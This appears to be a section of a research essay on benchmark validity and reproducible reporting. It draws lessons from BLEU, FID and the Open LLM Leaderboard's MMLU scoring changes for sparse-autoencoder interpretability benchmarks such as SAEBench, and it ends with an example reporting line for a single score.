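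Bean and colleagues give an example of how a benchmark can fail. Exam questions for students without calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A language model might do well on such an exam but struggle with larger numbers, so its score would be poor evidence of general mathematical ability. Liao and colleagues describe a more serious case in medicine. Many of the X-rays in one collection that showed a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain used to treat it. Classifiers learned to recognise the drain and did much worse on patients not yet treated. AxBench has a milder version of this problem, because a method that only counts words can detect most of its concepts.

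Researchers can check construct validity by comparing tests. Scores on two tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with scores on tests of unrelated abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 AI benchmarks. In SAEBench, SCR and TPP both test whether a concept has its own latents, so they should rank dictionaries similarly. If their rankings followed L0 or dictionary size more closely than each other, that would suggest they measure something else. Agreement wouldn't prove that they are valid, since two tests can share a fault.

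### What carries over to interpretability

The lessons about fair comparisons carry over most directly, because they don't depend on what a benchmark measures. Anyone proposing a new SAE can give the baseline the same tuning budget and run its current code instead of copying an old score. This matters especially for JumpReLU baselines, because SAELens' default settings for them have changed. Equal tuning may also save theoretical work, since, as Musgrave and colleagues point out, any explanation of an advantage that doesn't exist must be wrong.

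ImageNet's stable rankings are a weaker guide. The models that Recht and colleagues tested had original accuracies from about 20 to 83 percent, so the worst were unlikely to overtake the best. The order did change among the leaders, with the first model falling to third and the fourth rising to first. SAE designs often score as close together as those leaders. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, have ranked both first and last on SynthSAEBench in studies with different settings.

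Overfitting through reuse has probably been a smaller problem for SAE benchmarks than for ImageNet so far, because fewer people have used them. ImageNet had a decade of intense competition, while MIB's 2025 competition attracted ten methods. But some papers rely on score differences of about 0.01, which is within the possible error. With 200 dictionaries and the 35,000 test texts in SAEBench's original sparse probing suite, the error is on the order of 0.012 if the dictionaries are fixed in advance, and the worst-case error is on the order of 0.08 if they are designed using past scores. Choosing the best of many dictionaries could therefore affect results even if nobody overfits deliberately. Using a second set of texts only for the final comparison would remove most of this risk.

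Validity is a more serious problem because of what the labels describe. An ImageNet label names the object in a photograph, which is all the classifier has to identify. If reuse makes the score too high, researchers can measure the error with new photographs. The labels in sparse probing describe texts, for example whether a text is in French, rather than the features a language model uses. New French texts would show whether the SAE's latents still detect French, but not whether the model relies on the same directions. Similarly, Heap and colleagues found high interpretability scores for randomised models, and new text would not have made those scores evidence of learned concepts.

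This argument is weaker for people who use SAEs as tools. Someone who wants to detect harmful requests has labelled requests and cares about little besides detection, so a probing benchmark works for them much as ImageNet does for image recognition. The main dangers for them are weak baselines and overfitting. Validity matters most when researchers use the same score to support a claim about how the language model works.

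Repeating Recht and colleagues' experiment for sparse probing would take fairly little work. Researchers could collect new texts by the original procedures and rescore the 200 or so public SAEBench dictionaries without training anything. If the order changed, that would show that the current rankings depend on particular texts. If it stayed the same, researchers could trust the rankings of detectors, but would still need artificial data or experiments on the model itself to learn whether the best detectors are also the most accurate descriptions.

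## How shared baselines are maintained

When maintainers fix a shared metric, scores from the old version remain in published papers, and other researchers keep comparing new results with them. Researchers in translation, image generation and language modelling have dealt with this problem longer than interpretability researchers have. Their fixes were mostly good, but people were often slow to adopt them.

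### BLEU and the settings signature

Machine translation researchers usually compare systems by BLEU. It measures how many word sequences in a system's output, from single words to runs of four, also appear in a human translation, and it penalises output that is too short. Scores run from 0 to 100.

Before counting matches, the code splits both texts into tokens. Suppose the human translation contains "rich-text" and the system's has "rich text". The two words match only if the code splits at hyphens. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored one system in 12 language directions after preparing the texts in several common ways. From German to English, the same translations scored 31.2 with a popular tokenizer and 33.0 with the official one. The gap averaged about 1.0 over all directions, which was larger than the improvements many papers claimed. Post also checked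 seven influential papers and couldn't tell which settings four of them had used.

Post's repair was SacreBLEU, a program that downloads the human translation itself, so that users never handle it, and always applies its own tokenizer. It also prints a signature of its settings, which might end like this:

    t.wmt14+tok.13a+v.1.2.10

These fields give the test set, the tokenizer and the program's version. Earlier fields record whether upper and lower case count as different, the languages (here English to German), the number of human translations and the smoothing method. The test set needs its own field because this one has two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and many researchers didn't know that.

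Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that SacreBLEU was gaining users but was still far from standard. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40 percent of papers compared their results with scores copied from earlier papers, some of them without using SacreBLEU at all. Others compared a SacreBLEU score with one from a different program, or left out the signature. The survey ends in 2020, so adoption may be much higher now.

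Since October 2017, an older scoring script has displayed a warning that its scores depend on the user's tokenizer and that other groups are unlikely to reproduce them. Marie and colleagues found that papers often used the script anyway.

A signature also can't show whether a difference in scores is due to chance. To test that, researchers need the translations behind the old score, which a copied number doesn't include. SAE researchers are better off if the earlier group released its weights.

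### FID and the shrinking of images

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones. A network called Inception turns each image into a vector, and the score compares the averages μ and covariances Σ of the two sets of vectors:

    FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2·(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A lower score is better, and two identical sets score zero. If Inception produced only one number per image, the formula would reduce to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, averages of 5 and 6 with standard deviations of 2 and 1.5 would give 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

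Inception takes images 299 pixels wide, so FID code has to shrink larger ones. An image should be blurred before it is shrunk, and blurred more the more it shrinks, because otherwise fine detail turns into jagged artefacts. Two widely used FID programs didn't adjust the blur. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) shrank the same photographs of faces with and without the adjustment. The FID between the two sets should have been zero, but it was about 4.4. The FID scores of recent methods on these photographs typically differed by less than 1.

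They then scored one image generator, StyleGAN2, in several ways:

| How the code shrinks generated images | FID if real images get the adjusted blur | FID if real images get the same treatment |
|---|---|---|
| adjusted blur | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| PyTorch's method | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| no blur | 10.67 | 2.68 |

The largest errors come from processing the real and generated images differently, which happens easily because groups often download statistics that someone else calculated for the real images. Processing both sets the same way avoids these errors, but the crudest method then gives the lowest score, so researchers can't choose a method by its score. File format also affects the score. For a model trained on compressed pictures of churches, Parmar and colleagues lowered the FID from 4.00 to 3.48 by slightly compressing the generated pictures.

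The clean-fid library standardizes the procedure for computing FID scores and includes statistics for common sets of real images. Two of its modes reproduce the older programs' scores to within about 0.00002. The accompanying tables list each older model's published score, the score the developers got by repeating the old procedure, and the score under the new one. For one version of StyleGAN2, these are 2.84, 2.83 and 3.06. The first two nearly match, so readers can attribute the rise to the new procedure.

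Re-running old models also changed a ranking. In a comparison of programs that turn images of horses into images of zebras, MUNIT had a published score of 133.8 and DRIT 140.0, but the original evaluation had compressed their images. When the library's developers retrained both and saved the images without loss, DRIT scored 99.6 and MUNIT 120.5.

Other developers have adopted clean-fid only in part. The image-quality library IQA-PyTorch uses the new procedure by default, and its *Source code for pyiqa.archs.fid_arch* acknowledges that the FID code comes from clean-fid. But PyTorch's *Source code for ignite.metrics.gan.fid* credits one of the older programs. *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (2026) uses a third library, whose Inception network is a translation of the original one. The paper carefully lists the source of every set of reference statistics,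 but it follows an earlier paper and reports the lowest FID from three scorings of most final models.

Shared code can't remove randomness in training either. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained one model with 25 different seeds and drew ten sets of images from each copy. The scores ranged from 33.59 to 35.69, and retraining moved them 3.2 times as much as drawing new images did. They advise treating gaps below about 1.3 percent as inconclusive. This threshold is lenient because it is only one standard deviation between training runs. If two methods are trained once each, the gap between them would have to be about 3.5 percent for 95 percent confidence. Picking the lowest-scoring of three sets of images would lower a score by only about 0.3 percent, given the noise they measured.

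### Three versions of one exam

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam for language models, with four options per question and 57 subjects. In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face ranked open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored far below its published result. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the scoring code. MMLU's original code checks which of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability. HELM, a Stanford benchmark suite, requires the model to produce the right letter. The leaderboard used the Evaluation Harness, which at the time compared the probabilities of the full answers, including their text. The three implementations also used slightly different prompts.

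| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |

Falcon ranks third with the first two programs but first with the third. The Harness's errors lowered the scores of the three stronger models and raised the score of the weakest, so adding a constant to the old scores could not have corrected them.

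Volunteers changed the Harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model. It also published the exact code revision used to produce each set of scores. Stanford CRFM addressed the same problem in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024). It tested major models itself, using the same prompts for nearly all of them, released every prompt and answer, and compared the results with the scores the models' developers had reported.

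Many groups use the Harness, which now prints a version for each task. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of language models, lists the random seed and the versions of two supporting libraries along with its Harness scores. The developers avoided a popular program for running models faster because it changed some scores. Version numbers aren't always enough to reproduce a score, though. In the forum thread *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, a user ran the latest Harness on a maths model, couldn't get the leaderboard's numbers, and had to ask for the exact revision and command. The posted output lists "N/A" as the version of the maths test as a whole.

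### Rescoring and closing a leaderboard

The leaderboard's maths test was later found to have another scoring fault. It accepted an answer only if the model ended with a particular sentence, so a model that put the right answer in a box got no credit. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the repair took three lines of code, but the team then had to rescore all 3,751 submitted models. The models gained 4.66 percentage points on average. DeepSeek's models almost tripled their maths scores, and some models moved up 200 places or more in the overall ranking, though the top four stayed the same.

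A month later, burtenshaw, a Hugging Face employee, announced the end of the leaderboard. It had evaluated more than 11,000 models, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page. burtenshaw recommended several leaderboards run by other groups and argued that sharing the load was more sustainable than relying on one company. One user replied that those leaderboards mostly cover big developers' models, leaving hobbyists nowhere to compare their own, but admitted that evaluating large models costs money and suggested charging for it. Computing power had clearly been scarce. In January 2025, when a user called T145 asked about the backlog in *Are no models being evaluated due to the lighteval/MATH-Hard dataset being unavailable?*, a maintainer replied that the computing cluster was full.

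The data is still available after the closure. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* has the result files from the first version, which used an older set of tests. In 2025, Ai2, a non-profit research institute, similarly announced that its own leaderboard would keep past results visible but accept no new submissions. Readers can therefore still check old claims, but they can't get a new model scored on the same machines with the same code.

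### SAEBench's record

SAEBench's maintainers already follow several of these practices. According to the package page for SAE Bench version 0.6.0, they update the main code as other libraries change, and keep a separate branch that fixes the version of every dependency so that anyone can reproduce the paper. They also publish the scores of their own SAEs, together with two simpler baselines, the raw activations and the directions along which activations vary most, and provide scripts that reproduce the SAE training exactly.

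The maintainers advise using the same batch size (the number of texts processed at once) for every SAE in a comparison, because batch size can slightly change the results of some tests. The experience with BLEU suggests that many users will miss this advice, so it would be safer to save the batch size with each score. The code version should be saved too, since at least one published result file lists it as "Unknown".

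The list of tests has grown too. The first version of the paper counted seven metrics, and the last counted eight. The SAEBench page has nine entries under the heading of eight evaluations, because it now lists the 113-dataset probing test alongside the original one. A paper that reports "sparse probing on SAEBench" could mean either test. In Chanin's audit, the same Gemma Scope dictionary scored 0.023 higher on the newer test, a difference several times larger than that test's noise.

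SCR and TPP were still on the list in May 2026, without any warning. Chanin's audit, which advised researchers to stop using the two tests, appeared that month, so the maintainers had little time to react. It is unclear whether they have since changed or withdrawn either test.

If the maintainers withdraw the tests, it would probably be best to keep the code for people who need to check old results, remove the tests from the default run, and add a dated note explaining why. They could also retire only some settings, such as SCR with 500 latents, which did much worse in the audit than SCR with ten. Without one of these changes, someone starting a project today would learn of the audit only by chance.

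### What each practice costs

| Practice | Evidence that it helps | Cost | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version numbers | strong that versions matter: one Harness update moved LLaMA 65B by about 0.15 | almost nothing | maintainers |
| Settings signature | strong that hidden settings matter, little on whether signatures change habits | small once the code prints it | maintainers |
| Re-running old baselines | strong, in several fields | hours to weeks of computing | leaderboard hosts, or developers of new methods |
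| Held-out tasks | mixed: reuse hardly changed ImageNet's rankings | new data and someone to run submissions | hosts |
| Null baselines | strong for exposing weak metrics | two hours to several days of computing | developers of new methods |
| Documented retirement | a few examples, no comparison | a notice and some storage | maintainers |

Re-running old baselines is the practice with the best evidence, because it has repeatedly changed conclusions. It is also practical for SAEs. The whole suite takes just under two hours per SAE, so rescoring 200 dictionaries would take about 16 days on one consumer graphics card. The newer probing test alone takes 5 minutes per SAE, according to SAE Bench, so one person could rescore all 200 in about 17 hours whenever the test changes. A new paper needs only a few baselines, which takes far less time.

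Null baselines can also take little compute. The three that Korznikov and colleagues propose all need training, but Chanin's random dictionary doesn't, so using it takes no more compute than scoring one extra SAE. Any null has to suit the test. Shuffling the decoder, for example, can't affect probing scores.

Held-out tasks seem less urgent, partly because they need an organiser who keeps the answers secret and runs other people's submissions for years. Hugging Face stopped running submissions even though it had a large cluster. A second public set of texts that researchers agree to use only for final results might be more realistic in a field as small as SAE research, though it relies on trust.

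Most upkeep falls to a few people, who get little credit for it. In August 2025, clean-fid had about 1,100 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity, and 40 open issues, according to Ecosyste.ms' *clean-fid* page. Its code had last changed in July 2024, and the page listed 14 contributors and no funding links. A metric that should always give the same answer doesn't need frequent changes, so a year without any isn't necessarily a sign of neglect. But someone has to keep it working as the software around it changes. Pinning every dependency to a fixed version, as SAEBench's developers did for their paper, postpones this work even if no maintainer is available. It doesn't help with a model or graphics card that the old libraries don't support.

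### The case against standardising early

A metric can remain standard after better ones are available. Of the translation papers that Marie and colleagues examined, 98.8 percent used BLEU. Researchers had proposed at least 108 newer metrics over the decade. Many agreed better with human judges, but 89 percent of the 108 never appeared in another translation paper at the main conferences. Some reviewers asked for BLEU when it was left out. Relying on BLEU affected conclusions. In a 2020 Japanese-to-English competition, it scored one system 1.1 points above another that human judges and a newer metric, chrF, rated higher. Dufour and colleagues attribute the continued use of FID, a metric for image generation, partly to a decade of comparable scores, although critics have found that it is unfair to some kinds of model.

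For SAEs the danger is more immediate, because the field is young and researchers don't agree on what makes a dictionary good. If reviewers had started to demand SCR and TPP scores in 2025, developers would have spent a year raising scores that may not measure quality. Standard test conditions could have a similar effect, because if everyone tests on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, designs that work well elsewhere may never get attention.

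Waiting also has drawbacks. Post describes how researchers who study sentence structure adopted one scoring program, with a settings file that resolved ambiguous cases, and could safely compare results for almost thirty years. The Harness's maintainers suggest a compromise in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). They take no position on which tests people should run, but they give each test firm default settings that users can change.

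That approach would suit SAE research. Two groups that disagree about whether probing matters can still agree on how to run a probing test and what to report about it. Agreeing on a procedure carries some risk, because a bad formula may spread with the code, as happened with one version of explained variance. But a group can correct its score later if it has recorded its formula and released its weights, whereas it can't recover a year spent optimising the wrong metric.

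### A reporting line for one score

A line like SacreBLEU's signature could cover most of what readers need. This one uses invented scores for a new SAE:

    sparse probing 0.878 ± 0.002 (standard deviation, 3 training seeds)
    | test: 113 datasets, 5 latents
    | model: Gemma 2 2B, base version
    | hook point: residual stream leaving layer 12
    | SAE: new design, 16,384 latents, L0 80, 500M training tokens
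    | code: SAEBench 0.6.0, commit 23827bc, default settings
    | batch size 32, float32, special tokens skipped
    | baseline: BatchTopK, same size, L0 and data, retrained: 0.874 ± 0.003
    | null: random SAE, same L0: 0.745

The commit identifies the exact revision of the code, and the word "retrained" shows that the baseline isn't a copied score. A paper should also give the version of the training library, since SAELens' defaults have changed. Papers that report explained variance need to give its formula, and papers that test the effect of switching off latents need to give the token and edit size required by Noël's protocol.

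This line gives a reader enough information to check the claim without opening the paper's appendix, and to repeat the comparison. The new design leads by 0.004. With three runs of each design and this much spread between seeds, the lead would have to be about 0.006 to be reliable, so the result doesn't show an improvement. Both designs are far above the null, so training clearly helped.
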